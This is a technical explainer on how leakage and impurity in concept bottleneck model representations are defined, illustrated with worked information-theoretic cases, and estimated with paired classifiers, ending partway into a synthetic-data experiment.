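# Metrics for leakage and impurity in concept representations

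## Concept bottleneck models and why accuracy does not show what a concept score encodes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of named properties, called concepts, from an input such as a photograph, and then predicts a label from those concept predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the design and tested it on two tasks: grading knee arthritis from x-rays using findings such as bone spurs, and identifying bird species using attributes such as wing colour. The design is attractive because a person can inspect the concept predictions and overrule them. For example, a radiologist who recognises that a predicted bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how that affects the grade.

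This works as intended only if the score for "bone spur" carries information about bone spurs and nothing else. Often it carries extra information, which researchers call leakage, though their exact definitions differ. They call the part of leakage that concerns other concepts impurity. Several metrics now try to measure both. These metrics are needed because concept accuracy (the share of concept predictions that match the annotations) and task accuracy (the same share for the label), which nearly every paper reports, can both be high in a model whose scores leak heavily.

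### From photograph to species

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label in two steps. The concept encoder *g* maps the input *x* to concept representations *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and the label predictor *f* maps those to a label *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) without access to the input. Given a photograph of a raven, for example, the encoder might predict black plumage, a black beak and large size, from which the label predictor outputs "raven". The true concepts *c* are the values in the dataset's annotations. An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value and recomputes the label. If the encoder had wrongly predicted "medium" for the raven's size, the label predictor might have output "crow", and correcting the size could change the label to "raven".

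CBMs differ in what *g* passes to *f*. The narrowest choice is a hard value, 1 or 0. A soft representation is a probability, say 0.96. A logit is the unbounded number ℓ from which the network computes that probability as *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)); a logit of 3.2 gives 0.96 and a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99. Logits make interventions slightly awkward, because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of the concept's training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

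The widest choice is to represent each concept with a vector. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM) for datasets whose concepts do not fully determine the label. For each concept, a CEM uses the image to compute a probability *p* and two vectors, *c*⁺ for the concept's presence and *c*⁻ for its absence. It passes the mixture *p*·*c*⁺ + (1 − *p*)·*c*⁻ to the label predictor. If *p* is 0.1 but the concept is present, the intervention sets *p* to 1, and the label predictor receives only *c*⁺. But the network computes *c*⁺ from the image, so the label predictor can still receive different vectors for two birds with the same corrected concept.

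There are three common ways to train the two halves. Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so errors on the label can reshape the concept scores. Sequential training first fits the encoder to the concept annotations, then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs. Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concepts and gives it the encoder's predictions only at test time. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 19.9% for the joint model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 24.0% for the independent model. Average concept error differed little, at 3.1% for the joint model and 3.4% for the other two.

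### Two scores that both mean "present"

Concept accuracy usually counts a score as correct when it falls on the right side of 0.5. Scores of 0.96 and 0.99 therefore both count as "present", and the difference between them can encode other information without affecting accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, constructed scores for five binary concepts so that each score also encoded the other four. For present concepts, they divided the interval from 0.95 to 1 into 16 equal bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. They divided the interval from 0 to 0.05 in the same way for absent concepts. They then drew each score at random from the band that matched the other four concepts. If the bands are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, each digit shows whether one of the other concepts is present.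 A score of 0.96 lies in band 3, or 0011, so the first two of the other concepts are absent and the last two are present. A score of 0.99 lies in band 12, or 1100, so the first two are present and the last two are absent. Concept accuracy is 100%, yet one can recover all five concepts from any single score.

Ordinary training produces a looser version of this. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart et al., 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is absent in the lower two clusters and present in the upper two, while the label alternates with height (0, 1, 0, 1), so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. If the encoder scores each point by putting its height into the formula for *p* above, the clusters receive scores of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and the label can be read from the score.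 With trained neural encoders, Lockhart and colleagues got a label accuracy of 0.856 from soft scores and 0.495, which is chance, from the same kind of scores rounded to 0 or 1.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) had described this mechanism a year earlier. A concept probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it also carries some information about where the input lies in general. The demonstration used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every four and five removed. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the label was whether the digit is odd or even. The true concepts were therefore always 0 and useless for predicting the label, but a label predictor working from the soft scores still reached 69% accuracy. Training was sequential, so the label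 had not influenced those scores.

Rounding the scores removes most of the leakage, and Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage entirely to soft scores. That is probably too strong, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of hard concepts, even meaningless ones chosen at random, captured more about the MNIST data than one would expect.

### Bits, AUC and probes

Leakage and impurity metrics quantify how much one variable reveals about another. Some use information theory, and others use the performance of trained classifiers.

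The entropy H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*) measures uncertainty about *Y* in bits. A concept present in half of all images has an entropy of 1 bit, while one present in 90% of them has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "present" is usually right.

TabularToy, a synthetic dataset that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues adapted from Mahinpei and colleagues, is small enough to calculate the other information quantities by hand. Each example starts from three hidden numbers. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are. The model receives only seven non-linear functions of the hidden numbers. A setting δ controls how strongly those numbers correlate; at δ = 0 the concepts behave like three independent coin flips.

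Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another: I(*A*;*B*) = H(*A*) − H(*A*|*B*). Before any concept is known, the TabularToy label has 1 bit of entropy. If the first concept is present, the label is 1 with probability 3/4, and if it is absent, the label is 0 with probability 3/4. Either way, 0.81 bits of entropy remain, so the mutual information between the first concept and the label is 0.19 bits.

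Conditional mutual information measures how much learning *B* reduces uncertainty about *A* when *C* is already known: I(*A*;*B*|*C*) = H(*A*|*C*) − H(*A*|*B*,*C*). Someone who knows the first concept has 0.81 bits of uncertainty left about the label. Learning the second concept determines the label when the two agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leaves two equally likely labels. The average uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits, so the second concept provides 0.31 bits of information about the label given the first.

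The conditional version also defines a complete concept set as one that determines the label as well as the input does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the condition as I(*Y*;*X*|*C*) ≈ 0, meaning that the input adds almost no information about the label once the true concepts are known. TabularToy meets this condition exactly because its three concepts determine the label. Removing one concept loses up to half a bit of information about the label, which the encoder can often recover from the input and pass on through the two remaining scores.

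These sums are easy because every variable takes two values. Real concept scores are continuous and sometimes high-dimensional, so their mutual information can only be estimated. The alternative is a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a property from a representation to test whether the property can be read from it.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

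A probe can test how much extra information the banded scores of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues carry. Their five concepts are mildly correlated (the hidden variables behind them have a correlation of 0.25), so a probe given only the true value of one concept can predict another with an AUC of about 0.58. A probe given the banded score can in principle reach 1, although it has to resolve bands only 0.003 wide to do so. The extra information is measured by the gap between 0.58 and 1. The baseline is 0.58 rather than 0.5 because related concepts predict one another even in a model with no leakage.

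### The datasets

The image datasets dSprites and 3dshapes serve the same purpose as TabularToy, with more realistic inputs. dSprites consists of small grey images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, which vary in five properties: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use, each property becomes one binary concept (for instance, whether the shape lies in the left half of the image), and a fixed rule combines the concepts into one of eight labels. 3dshapes images show a coloured solid in a room and vary in six properties: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Because a program generated every image from known values, the annotations contain no mistakes, and experimenters can control how much the concepts depend on one another.

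The fourth dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), consists of real photographs and is much messier. Caltech lists 11,788 images of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. CBM papers generally use the version that Koh and colleagues prepared. Because the attribute annotations are noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows are labelled "black wings", for example, every photograph of a crow gets that label. They also dropped attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112.

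As a result, all images of a species share the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model which recognises the species can score 100% on concepts by outputting that species' labels, even when a labelled part such as the wing is not visible. The species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. By this argument, a model with 97% concept accuracy, like those of Koh and colleagues, must be predicting many attributes from the overall look of the species.

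The same choice of labels determines whether CUB's concepts count as a complete description of the task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treated the 112 concepts as complete in their CEM paper, which is fair for the species-level labels, since these give each species its own list. Saralajew and colleagues used the annotations of individual photographs as the true concepts, and the best classifier they trained on them identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while commonly reported accuracies for CBMs exceed 70%. Some of that gap is annotation noise, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph. A leakage figure on CUB therefore depends on which annotations are used as the ground truth.

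### Two models with similar accuracy

Koh and colleagues found that one of their jointly trained x-ray models, with λ set low, performed slightly worse when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. They concluded that task and concept accuracy together do not determine how well interventions will work. However, that model's concepts were poorly aligned with the annotations, so its failure was not entirely surprising.

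Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a cleaner case on the version of dSprites with independent concepts. They trained two CBMs, one that passes probabilities to the label predictor and one that passes logits. The two reached similar concept and task accuracy, with the logit model a little ahead. They then replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with their true values, which raised the probability model's task accuracy but markedly lowered the logit model's.

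The true concepts determine the dSprites label, so an incomplete concept set cannot explain why correcting concepts harmed the logit model. The intervention method might, since it set the logit model's concept scores to a 5th or 95th percentile and the other model's to exactly 0 or 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compared two logit models with the same encoder design but label predictors of different sizes. Correcting concepts still harmed the model with the smaller label predictor, and its concept scores were also less pure by their measures. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) likewise report that their leakage measures strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions.

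Leakage would explain the drop, because an intervention overwrites any extra information a score encoded about the label or other concepts. The corrections may also have produced combinations of values that were rare in the label predictor's training data. Similar accuracies are compatible with either explanation, so distinguishing between them requires measuring the scores themselves.

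## What counts as leaked information

Definitions of leakage differ in whether they count extra information about the label, the other concepts, or anything in the image. Each definition has its own formula, and a model that leaks a full bit under one can leak nothing under another.

### Four definitions

Let *C* be all the true concepts of an example and *Ĉ* all its concept representations, and let *c*ᵢ and *ĉ*ᵢ be the true concept and representation for a single concept *i*.

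Conditional leakage, I(*Y*;*Ĉ*|*C*), is the information that the concept representations *Ĉ* provide about the label *Y* beyond what the true concepts *C* provide. It equals H(*Y*|*C*) − H(*Y*|*Ĉ*,*C*). *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) both use this formula.

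Label excess, I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*) − I(*c*ᵢ;*Y*), measures how much more information a single concept's score carries about the label than its true value does. If the true value of "black wings" carries 0.2 bits about the species and the score carries 0.5, the excess is 0.3 bits. Concept excess, I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*c*ⱼ) − I(*c*ᵢ;*c*ⱼ), replaces the label with another concept, so it measures impurity. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a positive value of either as a form of leakage.

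Input excess, I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*X*|*c*ᵢ), is the broadest of the four. It covers everything a representation reveals about the input beyond the true value of its concept, whether or not that information relates to the label or another concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as I(*Z*ⱼ;*X*|*C*ⱼ) and call a representation minimal when it is zero, which means that any two images with the same concept value produce the same distribution of scores. Ordinary CBM training does not encourage minimality, because the concept loss rewards a representation for containing its concept, and a representation that encoded the entire image could satisfy it perfectly.

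Conditional leakage and input excess are never negative, but the two differences can be. In TabularToy, for instance, the first concept carries 0.19 bits about the label, so a score that is a pure coin flip has a label excess of −0.19 bits. Input excess is infinite for a noise-free score that varies continuously among images with the same concept value, because a number with unlimited decimals can hold unlimited information. Almudévar and colleagues add random noise to the representations of their own models, which keeps input excess finite. On real models, one can only estimate these four quantities, and the estimators introduce errors.

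### Three exact cases

In the cases below, every concept and hidden property is an independent fair bit, and every score takes only a few values, so the numbers can be calculated by hand.

Case A has two concepts, and the label is 1 if at least one of them is present (*y* = *c*₁ OR *c*₂). The second score equals the second concept. The first score encodes both concepts. It is 0.01 when both are absent, 0.04 when only the second is present, 0.96 when only the first is present, and 0.99 when both are present. Rounding the first score always gives the correct value of the first concept.

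Conditional leakage is zero here. The true concepts determine the label, so H(*Y*|*C*) = 0 and the scores cannot add information about it. The first concept's label excess is 0.5 bits. The label is 0 only when both concepts are absent, which happens a quarter of the time, so H(*Y*) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits. If the first concept is present, the label must be 1. If it is absent, the label equals the second concept, which is a fair coin. That gives H(*Y*|*c*₁) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the true concept carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the label. The score determines the label, so it carries all 0.811 bits, which is 0.5 bits more than the true concept carries.

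Case B has one concept *c* and one bit *r* that is not among the model's concepts. The label is the pair (*c*, *r*), with four equally likely values and 2 bits of entropy. The encoder mistakenly outputs a score equal to *r* instead of *c*. Once *c* is known, the only uncertainty left about the label is the 1 bit in *r*, and the score removes it, so conditional leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. But the score alone and the true concept alone each carry 1 bit about the label, so the label excess is 1 − 1 = 0.

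Concept accuracy would reveal the problem with this encoder, since *r* matches *c* only half the time. Milder versions are harder to detect because an encoder that sometimes mispredicts its concept usually loses some information about the label, which offsets whatever has leaked in.

Information can also leak through the relation between concept scores, even when no individual score shows it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail", which cannot distinguish cats from dogs. The encoder could still score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the label predictor could compare the two scores to tell the animals apart.

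Case C is an extreme version of this. It has two concepts and two further bits, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the label is 1 when *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ (*y* = *r*₁ XOR *r*₂). Each score rounds to the value of its own concept, and the finer digits encode *r*₁ in the first score and *r*₂ in the second. The concepts carry no information about the label, so H(*Y*|*C*) = 1 bit. The two scores together reveal *r*₁ and *r*₂, which determine the label, so H(*Y*|*Ĉ*,*C*) = 0 and conditional leakage is 1 bit.

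If the first score shows that *r*₁ is 0, the label equals *r*₂, and if it shows that *r*₁ is 1, the label is the opposite of *r*₂. In both cases the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first score alone therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so I(*ĉ*₁;*Y*) = 1 − 1 = 0. The true concept alone also gives no information about the label, so the label excess is 0. The same argument applies to the second score. Yet a label predictor with access to both scores can be right every time, even though every concept prediction is correct and each label excess is 0.

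In Case A, the first score determines the second concept, while the first true concept carries no information about it, so the concept excess is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In Case C, neither score carries any information about the other concept. For noise-free scores with finitely many values, input excess is the entropy of the score given its concept. In each case, a score that carries an extra bit can take two equally likely values once its concept is fixed, so its input excess is 1 bit.

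| Bits | Case A, first concept | Case B | Case C, each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional leakage (whole model) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label excess | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept excess | 1 | no other concept | 0 |
| Input excess | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Where the disagreement comes from

Label excess misses the leak in Case B because it is a net figure. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*) − I(*c*ᵢ;*Y*) = I(*ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*|*c*ᵢ) − I(*c*ᵢ;*Y*|*ĉ*ᵢ).

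The first term on the right is the label information in the score that is not in its concept, and the second is the label information in the concept that is missing from the score. In Case B both terms are 1 bit, so a label excess of zero shows only that the two terms are equal.

Label excess misses the information in case C because it is computed on one score at a time. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the standard term "synergistic" for such information, which emerges only when two variables are available together. The problem can get worse with more concepts. If the label were the parity of ten further bits spread over ten scores, any nine of those scores would carry no information about it.

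One possible fix is to subtract over the whole set of concepts instead, I(*Ĉ*;*Y*) − I(*C*;*Y*). This correctly gives 1 bit in Case C, but still gives 0 in Case B, where the gain and the loss cancel. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related measure, which compares how well classifiers predict the label from growing groups of predicted and true concepts. This measure is zero whenever the predicted concepts never predict the label better than the true ones.

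The cats and dogs are only an illustration, and it is unclear how often trained models hide information as thoroughly as in Case C. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a CBM on two of the three TabularToy concepts and reached a label AUC of 0.999, against 0.875 for a network given the two true concepts, so the scores must have carried most of the missing information. But each score by itself also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. At least in that model, the leak was detectable from single scores.

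Case A has a different cause, which is that the definitions differ in which concepts are treated as already known. The first score adds half a bit of information about the label if only the first concept is known, but nothing if both are known, because its only extra content is the second concept. Conditional leakage therefore cannot measure information that has only moved from one concept into another's score.

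Conditional leakage has a strict upper bound. The encoder computes *Ĉ* from the input, so once the concepts are known, the representations cannot add more about the label than the input does: I(*Y*;*Ĉ*|*C*) ≤ I(*Y*;*X*|*C*). For a complete concept set the right-hand side is zero, so the conditional leakage of every model trained on it is also zero, however entangled the model's scores are. That includes the dSprites model from earlier, whose accuracy fell when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected its concepts. CUB's species-level annotations are complete in this sense, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the 112 concepts to study an incomplete set. Their leakage estimate shrank as they restored concepts.

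Conditional leakage, by construction, arises only when the concepts do not fully determine the label. Makonnen et al. and Almudévar et al. both describe leakage in this way, but under the other definitions it can occur even when the concepts do determine the label. Mahinpei et al. trained a CBM on all three TabularToy concepts, which together determine the label and are independent of one another. They could still predict the other two concepts from each concept's score with an AUC above 0.6, where a pure score would give about 0.5.

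Input excess also includes information unrelated to the label or any concept. Almudévar and colleagues trained CBMs on 3dshapes with the object's orientation left out of the concept set and unrelated to the label. The models had no incentive to keep information about orientation, yet their representations removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about it. This information does not count toward conditional leakage, label excess or concept excess.

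### A probability that also reveals visibility

A concept score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the bird images that receive a score of 0.7 have the concept. Even a calibrated score carries information about how clearly the image shows the concept, which is a property of the photograph rather than the bird.

Suppose half of all birds have a solid breast pattern, and half of all photographs show the bird from the front and half from behind, independently of the pattern. For a front view, the encoder always outputs the correct label, 1 or 0. For a rear view, which hides the breast, it outputs 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they also reveal the view, because only rear views receive 0.5.

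Input excess is 1 bit for any label, because the score for a bird with a solid breast is 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, depending on the view. Conditional leakage depends on the task. If the label is the breast pattern itself, the true concept determines it, so conditional leakage is 0. Label excess is −0.5 bits, because the score identifies the pattern only in front views and so provides 0.5 bits about the label, while the true concept provides 1. If the task is instead to separate two species, one always photographed from the front and the other always from behind, the breast pattern provides no information about the species and the score determines it completely. Conditional leakage and label excess are then both 1 bit.

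Concept excess depends on whether a predicted concept is compared with another concept's true value or with its predicted value. Suppose a second concept, "striped belly", is independent of the breast pattern and is also hidden in rear views. The breast score gives no information about whether the belly really has stripes, so the concept excess is 0 when measured against the true value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead compares models by how much information two predicted concepts share, relative to their true values. Both predictions are 0.5 for every rear view, so they share 1 bit, while the true concepts share none, which makes the excess 1 bit.

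Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset on this principle. Points with one label come from overlapping clusters, where nobody could determine the concept, and points with the other label come from well-separated ones, so an uncertain score reveals the label. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use of uncertainty and use the word "leakage" only for other information about a point's position. To keep the uncertainty without the leakage, they used Monte Carlo dropout, running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off each time and averaging the resulting 0s and 1s. Label accuracy was 0.952, compared with 0.519 for ordinary hard predictions. On the four-cluster dataset described earlier, where the label alternates with height, the same averaging gave only 0.497, so it did not restore the positional information.

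A third dataset supports the method less well. Its clusters overlapped only slightly, and averaging reached 0.595, compared with 0.995 for ordinary soft scores. Either most of the soft scores' advantage came from position, or dropout captured the uncertainty poorly. Conditional leakage does not separate position from uncertainty in any of these datasets, because it includes everything the score reveals about the label beyond the true concept, including uncertainty.

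In a real example from Ragkousis and Parbhoo, the label predictor is a decision tree, which divides images by one concept at a time. They first grew the tree on the true concepts, then let it split on calibrated concept probabilities where it had run out of useful splits. The true concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70% for the red-bellied birds and higher for the vast majority of the red-headed ones. By their formula this is leakage, but they call it intuitive because red-headed woodpeckers have plain white breasts while red-bellied ones often show orange dots. The extra information seems to be how solid the pattern is, which a yes-or-no annotation discards.

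On intensive-care records, the same method produced a less sensible rule, in which patients were more likely to live when the model was over 90% confident that their kidneys were in severe condition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo interpret rules like this as a sign of noisy annotations.

Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage in words as concept scores encoding more than the probability that the concept is present. A score equal to that probability would not count as leaking under this description, but it can under their formula, which conditions on the concept's true value. Conditioning on the probability as well would fix this, because the score would then add no information. However, experimenters know the probability of the concept given each image only for data they generated themselves.

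Requiring zero input excess is stricter still, and when some images are ambiguous, only a useless representation can meet that requirement. A minimal representation has the same distribution for every image in which the concept is present, and likewise for every image in which it is absent. If a rear view could belong to either group, its score must follow both distributions, because the encoder receives only the image. The two distributions must then be identical, so the score carries no information about the concept. Almudévar and colleagues penalise input excess instead of forbidding it. On CUB, concept accuracy fell slightly, from 96.3% under their weakest penalty to 95.8% under their strongest, though those species-level annotations also leave less room for ambiguity than real photographs do.

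The calibrated score does not mislead a person who reads 0.5 as "cannot tell", but a label predictor that uses 0.5 as evidence for a species could.

### Encoded and used

The four formulas depend only on the inputs, concepts, labels and representations, so replacing the label predictor would not change their values. They measure what information the representations encode, but not whether the model uses it. Conditional leakage and label excess count only information that could help predict the label, while concept excess and input excess have no such restriction.

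In Case A, one label predictor could round both scores and output 1 if either is 1. Another could decode both concepts from the first score and ignore the second. Both are right on every image, and all four formulas give identical values for the two models. Changing the second score from 0 to 1 on an image with neither concept changes the rounding predictor's output to 1. The decoding predictor's output stays at 0, because the first score still encodes the second concept as absent. The two models' outputs never differ on unaltered images, so only changing the scores can distinguish them.

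Espinosa Zarlenga argues more generally that no property of the representations alone can guarantee that interventions will work. For example, hybrid CBMs place extra unlabelled activations beside the concept scores. An intervention overwrites only the concept score and leaves the extra information intact, yet large hybrid models trained jointly in the usual way hardly improve when someone corrects their concepts. They did improve when training also penalised label errors made with the true concepts filled in. This penalty affects the encoder as well as the label predictor, so the improvement may not come only from how the label predictor uses the representations.

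Researchers often define leakage as information that the label predictor uses, and then measure the information that the concept representation encodes. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it as unintended information that is "used to predict" the label, but their formula is for conditional leakage, which does not depend on whether the predictor uses the information. Havasi and colleagues also describe leakage as information that the label predictor learns to use.

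The decision trees come closer than the formula to measuring the information the model uses. The tree is itself the label predictor, so the model uses every split on a soft score to make predictions. On handwritten sixes, eights and nines, with stroke measurements as concepts, one such split reduced the uncertainty about the digit by 0.230 bits and raised accuracy within its group from 44.9% to 57.7%. With jointly trained scores, the corresponding split reduced uncertainty by 0.968 bits and gave 80.7% accuracy. However, a tree that accepts a split only if it reduces uncertainty would find no leakage in Case C, where neither score helps without the other.

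Another approach is to pair one model's label predictor with another model's encoder. A label predictor that relies only on whether each concept is present should work about as well with any accurate encoder. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore treats a large drop in performance after a swap as a sign that the original encoder and label predictor had adapted to each other's leaked encodings.

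A model can also have a low leakage score when its predictions don't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports an average label excess of 0.0017 for an energy-based concept bottleneck model (CBM), which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, and 0.0523 for a standard CBM. The energy-based model's score was lower because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

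## Estimating leaked label information by comparing two classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies in conditional leakage, H(*Y*|*C*) and H(*Y*|*Ĉ*,*C*), from how well trained classifiers predict the label.

### The procedure

The method compares a concepts-only classifier, which predicts the label from the true concepts, with a combined classifier, which predicts it from the true concepts and the concept representations together. Each classifier's log loss is the average of −log₂ *q* over held-out examples, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 bits. The leakage estimate is the concepts-only loss minus the combined loss.

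Suppose two equally common woodpecker species have identical concepts. The concepts-only classifier can do no better than give each species a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. If the combined classifier gives the correct species a probability of 0.8 on every test photograph, its loss is 0.32 bits, and the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.68 bits.

The combined classifier needs the true concepts as well as the scores, because otherwise a leak like the one in Case B would cancel out. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses the same design to study language models. It measures how much the second contextual layer of ELMo reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what a fixed embedding of the word reveals. Comparing a probe on the layer with a probe on the embedding gave an estimate of 0.16 bits. When the probe on the layer also received the embedding,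 the estimate rose to 0.20 bits.

Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, so Makonnen and colleagues calibrate both classifiers by temperature scaling before they subtract. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a single number *T*, fitted on reserved examples. If a classifier outputs logits of 4 and 0 for two labels, it gives the first label a probability of 0.98, and its log loss is 5.8 bits when the second label is correct. With *T* = 2, the logits become 2 and 0, the probability falls to 0.88, and the loss for the same mistake falls to 3.1 bits. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) adds that the method is robust to overfitting because it has only one parameter.

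### The error is a difference of two misfits

A classifier's expected log loss equals the true entropy only if its probabilities are exactly right. Let *p* be the true probability of the label given the classifier's inputs, and *q* the classifier's probability. Since −log₂ *q* = −log₂ *p* + log₂(*p*/*q*), averaging over examples gives

expected log loss = entropy + *K*.

Here *K* is the average of log₂(*p*/*q*), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures the classifier's misfit and is never negative. If a label is a fair coin flip and the classifier always gives one side a probability of 0.8, its loss is ½ × 0.32 + ½ × 2.32 = 1.32 bits. The label's entropy is 1 bit, so the misfit is 0.32 bits.

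Writing *K*₁ for the misfit of the concepts-only classifier and *K*₂ for that of the combined classifier, the subtraction gives

estimate = [H(*Y*|*C*) + *K*₁] − [H(*Y*|*Ĉ*,*C*) + *K*₂] = I(*Y*;*Ĉ*|*C*) + *K*₁ − *K*₂.

The estimate is too high when the concepts-only classifier fits worse than the combined classifier, and too low when it fits better. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on leakage, even though each log loss is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates. It is negative whenever *K*₂ exceeds *K*₁ by more than the true leakage. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derived the same error for probes of language models and had no remedy for the negative values.

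Overfitting lowers the estimate. The combined classifier has more inputs, and with few training examples it can learn patterns that do not hold on new data. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip that neither the concepts nor the scores help to predict. If the concepts-only classifier correctly assigns each side a probability of 0.5 and the combined classifier assigns 0.8 to an arbitrary side, the estimated leakage is 1 − 1.32 = −0.32 bits.

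A classifier that is too simple can make the estimate too high. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present (*y* = *c*₁ XOR *c*₂). The concepts determine the label, so conditional leakage is zero. But a linear classifier cannot represent this rule, so the best it can do from the concepts is output 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. Suppose also that the first concept's score is 0.01 or 0.04 when the concept is absent and 0.96 or 0.99 when it is present, with the higher value in each pair meaning that the label is 1. Subtracting 0.95 times the true concept from the score leaves 0.01 or 0.04, which a linear classifier can separate. The combined loss is then close to zero, and the estimate is about 1 bit.

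Hewitt and colleagues define information relative to a type of classifier, so they would not call that bit an error. By their definition, the score gives a linear classifier 1 bit that it could not get from the concepts. This quantity is arguably more useful if the CBM's own label predictor is linear, although it is no longer I(*Y*;*Ĉ*|*C*). Hewitt and colleagues also prove that this quantity cannot be negative if that type of classifier can ignore any of its inputs, so a negative estimate from such classifiers indicates imperfect training or too little data.

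Temperature scaling corrects some of these misfits. In the coin-flip example, a very large *T* would move the combined classifier's output to 0.5 and the estimate to zero. In the XOR example it would change nothing, because the linear classifier's output of 0.5 is already calibrated. A single *T* also cannot correct a classifier that is equally confident about easy and hard examples. Suppose the inputs determine the label in half of all photographs and give no information about it in the rest, so the true entropy is 0.5 bits. A classifier that is 95% confident everywhere is right 75% of the time. The best *T* lowers its confidence to 75%, which makes it calibrated, but its loss is still 0.81 bits. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that, for some models, even a temperature chosen with knowledge of the true label probabilities does not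 achieve calibration.

When there are only a few concepts, estimating H(*Y*|*C*) from counts avoids the ambiguity about direction. For each combination of concepts, one computes the entropy of the observed label frequencies. *Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning*, a linguistics paper from 2020, points out that this method underestimates entropy on average while log loss overestimates it, so subtracting the log loss from the count-based estimate gives, on average, a lower bound on the information. This would work for TabularToy, whose three concepts have eight combinations. But 50 binary concepts have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so almost every example would have its own, the estimated entropy would be near zero, and the lower bound would be useless.

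McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, used such a difference to estimate the information shared by related news articles, and got 120.34 bits. After they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value should have been close to zero, the estimate was −2.38 bits. An error of that size is small next to 120 bits, but it would exceed the 2.32 bits that a label with five values can hold. Predicting a label is much simpler than modelling whole articles, so a label classifier's errors should be smaller. The shuffling test would still be useful for leakage, because shuffling the scores between examples makes the true leakage zero, and the estimate then shows how much the additional inputs alone distort the result.

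### Planted leakage

Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimate on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example starts as a list of *d* random numbers, called features. For each of the *k* concepts, they took a random weighted sum of the first *b* features, added noise, and converted the result to a probability with the formula that turns a logit into *p*. They then set the concept to 1 with that probability, and to 0 otherwise.

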